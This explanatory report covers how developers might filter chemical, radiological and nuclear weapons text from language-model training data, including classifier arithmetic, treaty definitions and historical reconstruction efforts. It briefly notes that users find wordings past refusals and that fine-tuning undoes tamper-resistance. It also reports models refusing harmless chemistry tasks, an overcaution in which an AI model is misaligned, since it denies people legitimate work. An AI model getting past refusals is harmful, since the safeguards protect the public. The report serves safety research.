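# Filtering Chemical, Radiological and Nuclear Weapons Content from Training Corpora

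## What a pretraining filter does, and the four kinds of weapons knowledge

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before training a model, its developer runs software over the training text and removes whatever the software rates as dangerous. One use is to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which governments and AI companies group as CBRN.

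Nearly all published work on filtering weapons text concerns biology, and the results may not carry over to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Industrial chemists and physics teachers depend on much of the knowledge that a chemical or nuclear filter would target, and some nuclear knowledge is secret by law.

### How a model gets its knowledge

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over time the predictions come to reflect the facts in the text. Developers call this stage pretraining and the text a pretraining corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks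 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a shorter stage afterwards, called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Post-training mostly draws out knowledge and abilities the model already has. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

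Language models learn facts through repetition. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open research model, and measured at each step how likely the model was to complete them correctly. The probability rose each time a fact appeared and then declined, and knowledge accumulated from whatever gain remained. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93, late in training, between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the model's probability of recalling it.

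A filter can be useful without catching everything, because a model learns a rarely mentioned fact badly. But the model will still learn a fact that thousands of ordinary textbooks repeat, unless the filter also removes those textbooks. A model can sometimes learn even from rare material. For example, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray French phrases on English pages.

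### Score, threshold, removal, training

A filter consists of a classifier, which is a model or rule that scores text as hazardous or harmless, and a threshold score above which text is removed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter run at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers used a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness and removed those above the threshold. They then replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, to keep the corpus the same size, and trained a new model from scratch on the filtered corpus.

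Mistakes in a pretraining filter are hard to repair because training from scratch is so expensive. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer who learns after training that the filter missed something, or removed too much organic chemistry, cannot fix the finished model by running the filter again.

Filtering takes little computation if the developer chooses the method carefully. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. The one that did best on their test used a large language model to judge each document against a written definition of harm, but this took too much computation to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used a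 two-stage pipeline. The first stage checked about 410 million documents against a list of technical terms, and more than nine in ten passed without further reading. Documents containing at least two of the terms could then go to a classifier that read the text. Even with both stages in use throughout, the pipeline took less than 1% of the computation that training took.

A developer needs labelled examples to train and test a classifier, and their availability depends largely on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues could start from 24,453 biology papers that experts had selected for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public test of knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Chen and colleagues, who wanted to identify CBRN text in general, had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some. They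 generated the harmless documents from chemistry and biology questions and used no physics questions.

A stricter threshold removes more text. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, a very strict setting of their classifier removed about 5% of the documents and a looser one about 2%. A filter can also remove single tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole documents. When Rathi and Radford tried this, with medicine standing in for the dangerous subject, it suppressed medical ability just as much as removing whole documents and did less damage to ability in neighbouring biology.

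### What rarity does to the arithmetic

Three numbers describe how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of target text (the text the developer wants to remove) that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless text that the filter removes by mistake. Precision is the share of removed text that was target text. Unlike the other two, precision also depends on how common target text is, and weapons text is rare.

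In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, one in 100,000 is target text. The filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless documents | about 5,000,000 | about 995,000,000 | 999,990,000 |

Precision is 9,500 divided by roughly 5,009,500, or about 0.2%. The filter wrongly removed more than 500 documents for each one it correctly removed.

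In general, if *p* is the share of target text in the corpus, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A filter removes equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents when *f* = *pr* / (1 − *p*). With the numbers above, *f* is 0.00095%, or about one harmless document in 100,000. To reach that rate, the example filter would have to remove harmless documents about 500 times less often.

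Classifiers for other rare things have the same problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that at a base rate of 1%, a prediction tool must flag people who will reoffend violently at 99 times the rate of people who won't for half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the required ratio is 99,999, and the example filter's ratio is 190. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats an older calculation about finding web pages in a rare language. If 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in that language, a false positive rate of 0.01% brings in 10 million wrong pages.

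This is also why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on a corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' term list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% or 58%, depending on the test set, but more than a third of the test documents were target text. Used alone on the real corpus, the same list removed 8.42% of the documents, about 34 million. If target text were as rare there as in the invented example, roughly one removal in 8,500 would have been correct. Their target was a broad range of dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), which is probably much more common than that, and they chose to over-remove. Even so, the 44% doesn't measure how much of the text removed from the corpus was target text.

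Low precision leaves someone collecting pages in a rare language with a lot of junk, but a filter discards the pages it flags and keeps the rest. Discarding five million documents out of a billion removes half a percent of the corpus, which would hardly affect the model if the errors fell at random.

A classifier that looks for chemical weapons content makes its mistakes on chemistry, not on a random sample of documents. Suppose that ten million of the billion documents teach or discuss chemistry and physics, and that nearly all of the five million false positives are among them. The overall false positive rate is still 0.5%, but the filter has removed about half of the chemistry and physics documents. The useful ability a model loses because a filter removed harmless text is called collateral loss, and a false positive rate averaged over the whole corpus doesn't show it.

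A developer can lower the filter's threshold to catch more target text and accept more collateral loss, or raise it and let some target text through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this trade-off inevitable for any filter with labelling errors. It proposes steering the target knowledge into a reserved part of the model's weights and then erasing that part. On a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, this gave a better trade-off than filtering. However, Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can suppress a subject effectively with a lowered threshold and enough pretraining.

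### The case for filtering

Users cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned. The usual safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. Developers train models to refuse, but users find wordings that get past the refusal. Developers also run classifiers on the questions and answers, which works only as long as the model runs on a computer they control. Unlearning, a further round of training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, tends to suppress the knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of chosen texts), and often fewer, have consistently undone existing methods of making models resist tampering.

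This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer can't monitor how people use them or shut them down. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other copies will remain on private machines. Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release. Filtering has become the leading candidate for providing it because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters of this kind among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

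"Never learned" overstates what filters achieve in practice, though, and a model can learn the material later. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which again used medicine as the subject, filtering outlasted unlearning. But a model whose developers had also actively suppressed the subject during pretraining needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is more discouraging. It found that filtering could be reversed relatively easily in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose.

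How widely that result applies depends on what data an attacker can get. The protein researchers drew all their data from public sources. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good fine-tuning text on weapons will be scarce, since the harmless WMDP datasets and tests alone cost over $200,000 to make. Their argument seems stronger for nuclear weapon design, where governments hold the best text, than for chemistry, where a lot of relevant text is in libraries.

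Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that a user pastes into the conversation or that the model finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models used such text well. They add, reasonably, that a person with the search tool could have read the text without the model.

### Four kinds of weapon

Most of the evidence on filtering comes from biology because it has most of what an experiment needs. Researchers have a specific worry to investigate, which is that models already do well on tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that novices lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and notes that evaluations of chemical risk have had less attention. Biologists also have an open literature to sort and a public benchmark to test against. Much of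 the sensitive material is in specialist papers, whose distinctive vocabulary helps a classifier identify them. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. Chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge may or may not fit that description, and the four kinds of weapons knowledge also differ in other ways.

| Weapon | What a maker must know | What else is hard to obtain | Who else needs the knowledge | Who may lawfully define the dangerous part |
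|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | How to make a toxic agent, keep it stable and deliver it | Controlled ingredients, safe facilities | Chemical and drug industries, teachers, emergency services | Mostly anyone; a treaty publishes lists of chemicals, and export rules cover some technical detail |
| Biological | How to obtain, grow and spread a pathogen or toxin | The agent itself, laboratory skill | Doctors, vaccine makers, public health agencies | Mostly anyone; governments publish lists of agents, and export rules cover some technical detail |
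| Radiological | How to handle and spread radioactive material | A strong radioactive source, which regulators license | Hospitals, industrial inspectors, emergency planners | Mostly anyone; authorities hold back some security details |
| Nuclear | How to produce fissile material and design a weapon around it | The fissile material, which has taken states large programmes to make | Reactor engineers, physics students, arms inspectors | In full detail, only governments and the people they clear |

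A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Fissile material, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain the chain reaction that a nuclear explosion requires.

A filter can only withhold knowledge, so its value depends on how much a lack of knowledge holds a weapon maker back. The main obstacle to a radiological weapon is getting the radioactive source, so a filter seems unlikely to make much difference. The obstacle to a nuclear weapon is fissile material, but producing it takes knowledge as well as money and industry, and a state programme could benefit from help with it. Chemical weapons are the closest to biological ones in this respect, because know-how and ingredients are both obstacles. Chemistry also has the most harmless users, so a careless filter would do the most damage there.

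Filtering also raises the question of who decides what to remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques can serve censors, objects that tools for removing weapons text can remove a historical event or a political viewpoint just as easily, and that anyone who tampers with public data can affect models without their developers knowing. One answer is to publish a definition of what the filter targets so that outsiders can check it. Developers can partly do this in chemistry and biology, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even research on these risks may inadvertently breach security laws or weapons treaties, which is why researchers so often use harmless stand-ins.

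Specifying exactly which text is dangerous largely fails as an approach to nuclear content, because a private company that did so in enough detail to train a good classifier might produce a classified document. United States law has a category of secret information about nuclear weapons and related materials, called Restricted Data. Under the doctrine that such information is "born secret", it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

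## Chemical weapons knowledge and ordinary chemistry

The definition of a chemical weapon is public and takes up a few paragraphs of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 member states. It is difficult to turn into a filter because it depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, and a document in a training corpus does not show what its readers intend.

### A definition that rests on purpose

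The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It defines a precursor as any reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. Both count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes cover nearly everything chemists do, including industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity.

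Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty lists only the purposes it does not prohibit. A chemical outside every official list is still a weapon if someone means to use it as one. Chlorine, an everyday industrial chemical, is the usual example. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written after the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, explains that chlorine becomes a weapon when someone releases it deliberately to harm or kill. The drafters wanted the rule to cover chemicals that nobody had yet invented.

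The rule suits inspectors, who can visit a factory, measure its stocks and ask whether the amounts make sense for the stated business. A classifier has only the text, and a page on chlorine production contains the same information whether a water engineer or an attacker reads it.

Some documents have no peaceful purpose, such as a military manual on spreading a toxic agent over troops, and a classifier should recognise these fairly easily. Such documents are rare, and the difficulty is deciding where to draw the line among the rest. Classifiers that monitor conversations have an advantage because a user's request gives some evidence of what the user wants, whereas a filter has to judge a document before anyone has asked anything.

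### Three lists, and what they are for

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each list, based on the risk a chemical poses to the treaty and how widely it is used for peaceful purposes.

| Schedule | Risk | Peaceful use | What a filter would lose by removing every document that mentions these chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
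| 1 | High: past weapons, chemicals with similar structure and properties, and some precursors | Little or none | Mostly toxicology, emergency medicine, treaty verification and history |
| 2 | Significant: toxic enough to be used as weapons, or important in making scheduled chemicals | Some, but not large-scale commercial production | The same, plus parts of speciality manufacturing |
| 3 | Past weapons, other toxic chemicals, and chemicals important in making scheduled ones | May include large-scale commercial production | A good deal of industrial chemistry |

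Schedule 1 looks like a workable starting point for a filter because its chemicals have very little peaceful use. Removing all discussion of the bulk industrial chemicals in Schedule 3 would make a model useless to a chemical engineer.

The schedules set out what states should declare and inspectors should check, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Of the 65 precursors on an export-control list kept by the Australia Group, an association of more than 40 countries, 25 are in no schedule. The OPCW's own experts also expect new threats from chemicals outside the lists. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of its scientific advisers concluded that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate such chemicals but could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design them.

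A definition of target text also has to specify the kind of information to remove, not only the substances, because which information is dangerous changes from one schedule to the next. A developer would want to remove instructions for making a chemical with no peaceful use. Instructions for making a bulk industrial chemical are in textbooks, and removing them would protect nobody, so the only sensible target there is text about using the chemical to hurt people. A classifier therefore has to identify both the substance and the kind of information correctly.

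### The harmless documents

Many people write about toxic chemicals for good reasons, and a filter could keep some of their documents more easily than others. The difference depends mainly on whether a document explains how to make the substance.

Safety data sheets are the standard forms that suppliers send out with a chemical, covering its hazards, protective equipment, first aid and spills. A crude filter would remove many of them because they contain so many chemical names and identification numbers, and losing them would make a model worse at advising people who handle chemicals for a living. They contain almost nothing about manufacture, and they are easy to exempt because they follow a fixed layout that a classifier could learn quickly.

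Toxicology and emergency medicine are also mostly safe to keep. A toxicology paper reports what a substance does to the body and at what exposure, which might help someone choose between poisons but doesn't help them produce one. Filtering out emergency medicine could remove knowledge that doctors need to treat farm poisonings, which are far more common than nerve agent attacks. Some insecticides block the same enzyme as nerve agents, so treating either kind of poisoning may require the same knowledge.

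Histories and news reports usually describe what people did with a chemical and who suffered. A model trained without them would know little about the use of gas in the First World War or the 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. A classifier can generally recognise a historical narrative, but some histories of weapons programmes include technical detail, and a developer would have to decide how to handle those.

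Treaty verification is a harder case, because inspectors and their laboratories publish technical work on detecting and identifying banned chemicals, and it is full of the names a filter searches for. The OPCW's working group wants AI to help process states' declarations, train inspectors and interpret complicated laboratory readings. A general model trained without this literature would be a worse starting point for that work. This may be fixable, since the group favours purpose-built models for laboratory analysis, and an organisation with its own data could restore the missing knowledge through further training.

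Pesticide research is harder still to filter, since a paper on a new insecticide may report how the chemists made it, how toxic it is to insects and mammals, and which related compounds they tried. Field trials and studies of residues on crops can stay. The laboratory sections are a problem because the chemistry may be close to that of a banned substance even though the purpose is entirely agricultural. Removing them would weaken a model's knowledge of crop protection, including the search for compounds less toxic to people.

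Patents are probably the hardest case for a filter. An inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so a chemical patent nearly always contains instructions. It may also claim a family of related compounds in one sentence. Removing every patent that mentions a toxic intermediate would also remove much of the practical organic chemistry in the corpus.

Removing single passages instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, might help with both patents and pesticide papers. A filter could then cut a hazardous laboratory section and leave the rest of the paper, though it would still need to tell hazardous sections from ordinary ones. The WMDP benchmark paper includes a chemistry test but leaves chemistry out of its unlearning experiments, which seems reasonable given how closely related the harmful and harmless material are.

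### One substance, many names

A filter must recognize a substance in a document before it can assess the information about it. Customs officers have the same difficulty, which Costanzi and Koblentz, a chemist and a specialist in weapons policy, have described in detail. A chemical may have many synonyms, including a trade name, one or more systematic names that spell out its structure, a military designation and an abbreviation. Control lists usually give only one name per entry. Many also give a registry number, a unique identifier that the American Chemical Society assigns to each substance in the published literature. But versions of the same chemical that differ only in their isotopes (heavier or lighter forms of an atom) have different numbers.

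Some schedule entries cover a whole family of chemicals, described as a fixed core with variable groups attached. A family has no single registry number, and a keyword list containing only the entry's name would match hardly any of its members. The OPCW publishes a handbook to help with this. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's treaty office, the 2024 edition covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. The OPCW creates its own key for any chemical without a registry number. The handbook still covers mainly what states have declared, not everything the families include. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has advised against relying solely on registry numbers to decide what a schedule covers.

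Chemists also write molecules as strings of letters and symbols that encode which atoms connect to which. Software can read them, but they look nothing like chemical names, and the same molecule can often be written in several ways. Databases of chemical reactions consist largely of these strings. A typical record might contain the structures of the reactants and product and a reference, with no description of what the product is for.

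A keyword filter searches for exact strings. It is fast, but it flags a history book and a laboratory manual alike if both contain a listed word, and it misses any form of a name that is not on its list. Adding synonyms raises recall, but it also raises false positives, because short abbreviations and common trade names have other meanings. A list of ordinary names may match nothing in a reaction database.

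A prose classifier uses the surrounding language, so it can learn that a paragraph about treating patients is harmless and that one about producing an agent in bulk is not, even when the writer uses an unfamiliar name. In practice, classifiers often rely on the same vocabulary as a keyword list. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag conversations that look harmful. A few high-scoring words could dominate the decision, so harmless expert discussion set off false alarms. The problem persisted even though an earlier version had trained on a substantial amount of harmless specialist text, which suggests that more harmless examples alone won't fix it.

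They required several separate stretches of text to support an alarm. With the false positive rate held at 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by about 36% relative to earlier methods on their biology tests. The gains on chemistry were more modest, between 1.6 and 7.9 percentage points on a score that emphasises low false positive rates. A corpus filter needs a much lower false positive rate. In the hypothetical corpus of one billion documents described earlier, a 1% rate is about a thousand times too high for even half the removals to be correct.

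Reaction records contain hardly any prose, and a classifier trained on articles and web pages has little basis for scoring a line of structure notation. Software that can parse chemical structures would do better. Costanzi and Koblentz propose a tool that converts any name or registry number into a chemical structure and checks it against the lists of controlled chemicals, including those that cover whole families. They intend it for customs and industry, but a developer could run something similar on the chemical parts of a corpus. It would identify the substance but not the purpose of the text, since a structure match looks the same in a poison-control database as in a weapons report.

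Removing individual records may also have limited benefit because a model still learns how reactions work in general from the remaining records. A chemist who has never read about a particular compound can often reason about how to approach it, and a model that is good at chemistry may be able to do some of this too. That ability comes from the ordinary chemistry that the developer wants to keep.

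### What ends up under the word "hazardous"

One response to these difficulties is to collect official lists of dangerous chemicals and treat whatever is on them as the target. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined such lists to build a safety benchmark for models that work with molecules. It used the result to test refusals, not to filter a corpus, but it shows what such a collection contains. The sources were lists from the United States agencies that control drugs and explosives, a list of extremely hazardous substances from the Environmental Protection Agency, lists from the OPCW, and molecules from an earlier safety study. Removing duplicates left 774 molecules, and dropping those with unreadable structures or without reliable reaction data left 618.

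| Label in the benchmark | Before processing | Kept | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drug | 314 | 291 | 47% |
| Explosive | 88 | 63 | 10% |
| Chemical weapon or poison | 372 | 264 | 43% |

Nearly half the list is drugs. Governments control drugs because people abuse them, and explosives because they can detonate. The environmental agency's list is meant largely to help local officials prepare for accidents at industrial sites. Wang and colleagues put its chemicals under the same label as the OPCW's, so the label doesn't distinguish an industrial toxin from an agent that an army once stockpiled. These labels may be fine for testing whether a model behaves carefully around dangerous molecules, but a weapons classifier trained on them would learn to flag text about pharmacology, mining and factory safety. Its recall on the benchmark would also be a poor guide to its recall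 on weapons text.

The rest of the benchmark is better suited to the problem because it pairs each hazardous molecule with two requests for a laboratory procedure, which a model should refuse, and two harmless tasks, which it should complete. A model therefore cannot do well by reacting to the molecule alone. This roughly applies the general purpose criterion, using the type of request as a proxy for intent.

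One small general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, never complied with a harmful request, but it also refused 37% of the harmless tasks on hazardous molecules and all of the ordinary laboratory procedures for safe molecules. After the researchers' own safety training, their main model refused only 1% of the harmless tasks on hazardous molecules. However, its refusals of ordinary procedures rose from none to between 11% and 16%, depending on the form of the input. The safe molecules it refused to discuss were not especially similar to the hazardous ones, so resemblance to a dangerous molecule doesn't seem to explain the refusals. The model may have learned to associate procedures in general with harm. A filter's classifier could learn the same association and remove much of practical chemistry from the corpus.

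### Aum Shinrikyo

How much this matters depends on how far documents can take someone towards a chemical weapon. The best-studied case outside a state programme is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured many more. Richard Danzig, a former United States Navy secretary, and several colleagues studied the group's weapons programmes in 2011 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drawing partly on interviews with members.

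Aum had advantages that few violent groups have had. It was rich, owned land and companies, and had recruited people with university training in science, including an organic chemist who led the work on nerve agent. He made small amounts using published chemistry. The group then spent heavily on a plant to produce the agent in bulk, but the plant never worked as planned, and there were leaks and injuries among members. The agent used on the subway was impure. The group had made it in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the attackers spread it crudely. A purer agent and a better method could have killed far more people.

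The group struggled with production and delivery, and documents offered limited help with either. Much of what it lacked was practical skill, such as knowing what to do when equipment corrodes or a step that worked in a flask fails in a tank. People mostly learn this by doing it or from someone who has, and seldom write it down, so a training corpus contains little of it to filter. The published chemistry that the group did use was available to any trained chemist with access to a library, so removing it from a language model's training data would not have slowed such a chemist much.

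Aum's case offers only limited reassurance. Danzig and his colleagues judged its chemical programme to have been more capable than the subway attack suggested, and much more successful than its biological programme, which failed. It is also a single case from thirty years ago, when Aum's members could not ask an AI assistant for help with a fault. A model could plausibly give that help using general chemical engineering knowledge, which a weapons filter would not remove, even if it had never read anything about weapons.

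The OPCW's working group notes that AI combined with automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill, although such laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research. For now, a chemical filter would probably most hinder people who have less training than Aum's chemist and could not find or understand the relevant papers without help.

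## Nuclear and radiological knowledge and the teaching of physics

Nuclear knowledge is easier to sort than chemical knowledge. Universities everywhere teach general nuclear physics. The engineering of reactors, nuclear fuel and uranium enrichment has a large civil literature. Most of what governments know about designing and manufacturing weapons is secret. A filter has little reason to remove the physics and could remove the weapons text with little loss, but the engineering poses the same problem as industrial chemistry.

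### What a filter could take out

General nuclear physics covers why some atoms split, what radiation they give off and how a chain reaction grows. Weapon designers need it, but so do radiographers, astronomers and geologists who date rocks. For *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), nuclear specialists wrote 100 questions to test how well language models understand the field. One asks how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains, another how many uranium-235 atoms there are in a cubic centimetre of natural uranium, and a third why some reactors have "poison rods", which absorb neutrons. A keyword filter could easily remove all three, although they are ordinary student exercises. Removing this material would do little to prevent weapons development, because it is in standard textbooks, and it would make a model worse at physics.

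Reactor and fuel engineering covers the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel afterwards. Two of these steps can also supply material for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the same technology can serve a power station or a weapons programme. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, which a few countries do for civil reasons. A filter could try to remove detailed text on building enrichment and reprocessing plants, and keep text on running reactors, reactor safety and the economics of nuclear power. This would harm companies that make reactor fuel the most. It would also harm the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil material to weapons, because its inspectors need to understand how a plant works well enough to notice when its operator is misusing it.

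Weapon design is the easiest of the three to remove because public corpora contain very little of it, mostly histories, declassified documents and speculation by physicists and hobbyists. Hardly any civilian jobs depend on the technical parts. Arms-control specialists are the main exception, but most of what they need is in neighbouring subjects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. A careful filter would keep the seismic, sound and radioactivity measurements the organisation uses, but a careless one would remove a lot of them, along with histories of the Cold War and studies of fallout.

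| Body of knowledge | Where it is written down | What a filter could reasonably remove | Who would lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General nuclear physics | Textbooks, lectures, encyclopaedias | Nothing | Students, medicine, most of physics |
| Reactor and fuel-cycle engineering | Journals, industry and regulators' reports, patents | Detailed text on building enrichment and reprocessing plants | Fuel companies, safeguards inspectors |
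| Weapon design and manufacture | Mostly classified files, with fragments in public | The technical fragments | A few arms-control specialists and historians |

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon involves no chain reaction, so making one requires almost none of the physics behind nuclear weapons. The relevant knowledge comes from radiation protection, medical physics, and the rules for guarding radioactive sources, and nearly all of it exists to prevent harm.

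A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how little knowledge it takes to spread radioactive contamination. Scavengers took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open for scrap without knowing what it was. Four people died, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 others for contamination. The accident happened because the clinic failed to secure the source, and restricting access to technical information would not have prevented it.

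Accounts of the Goiânia accident are also standard material for emergency planners, and a filter for text about spreading radioactive material would probably flag them. Specialists generally expect a radiological attack to cause more fear and disruption than death, so good public information would be one of the main defences. A model that couldn't explain decontamination or how much risk a given dose carries would be a poor source of that information.

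Nuclear security is the area where withholding information might help. In a report published by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, Sarah Case Lackner and Zaheed Kara examine whether advanced AI could help someone defeat the security of nuclear materials and facilities. They divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, studied similar risks with nuclear security experts and concluded that AI was more likely to speed up existing threats to nuclear facilities than to create new ones. A filter could remove descriptions of security at particular sites, although operators shouldn't publish those anyway. Much of the other information a thief might want, such as how to deceive a guard or break into a computer network, has nothing to do with radiation, so a CBRN filter wouldn't look for it.

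A filter for radiological weapons content could therefore remove a lot of useful text while catching very little that is dangerous. Licensing and guarding radioactive sources, and recovering old ones, seem much better uses of the effort.

### Working out what is missing

The case for filtering nuclear text is stronger, but it faces the same objection as in chemistry. A capable model might infer the removed material from the ordinary science its developer wants to keep.

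This could happen during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered over many documents. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. Without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning, the model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions using that fact. Models managed this kind of inference in a set of five tasks.

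This is a problem for filters, but identifying Paris is much easier than working out missing engineering. The model already knew a great deal about Paris from its original training and only had to recognise that it fitted the clues. A model trained on a well-filtered corpus would have no weapon design to recognise, so it would have to produce one and check that it was right. Some of what designers know also comes from experiments and tests, and reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has published.

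A model can also work through the physics when a user asks. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that as models approach the ability of physics undergraduates, they become more likely to produce information that United States law treats as secret. The comparison with undergraduates already looks dated. Allison and Herzog write that models matched undergraduates on certain tests in 2023 and showed specialised scientific skills by 2025, though these skills were often narrow and the models were less reliable than human researchers.

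### Physicists who tried it

People have tried several times to work out from public sources how nuclear weapons work. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes an attempt begun in the autumn of 1945 by nine physicists, chemists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the atomic bomb. They read prewar scientific papers and the government's published history of the project, which deliberately left out a good deal, and gave seminars on what they could deduce. When they tried to publish, a government reviewer accused them of having seen secret reports. They had worked out an idea that stayed classified until 1951. The reviewer was also suspicious of a number that came from the *New York Times* and alarmed by a technical term that was in the dictionary.

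They may have had help without knowing it. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected that they had tested their guesses on former project scientists and watched the scientists' reactions. He had no proof, but the worry is reasonable for any experiment of this kind, because learning that a guess is right can be as useful as being given the information.

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design a credible one from public information. Officials had begun to worry that an unknown "Nth country" would join the nuclear powers. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published what the government has declassified about the experiment.

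The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The physicists could read anything unclassified, use the laboratory's computers for calculations and ask for unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They still needed security clearances, because their results would be classified from the moment they produced them.

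The laboratory had planned for the work to last one year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft report in December 1966 and presented the design for a "hypothetical test" the following April, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them the result would have made "a pretty impressive bang", by Dobson's account, and put it on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Other reviewers at the laboratory criticised the team for choosing the more interesting scientific problem when a government might have wanted quick results. The team agreed that it could have finished sooner.

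The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone didn't stop capable physicists from producing a design on paper. The participants knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists hadn't been sure of. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, telling Congress in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off". The participants also had twenty years of new public literature on explosives and nuclear physics. A language model has both advantages, with sixty more years of literature. Alex Wellerstein, the historian who wrote about the Pennsylvania group, told Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that any modern desktop machine would far outperform the team's computers.

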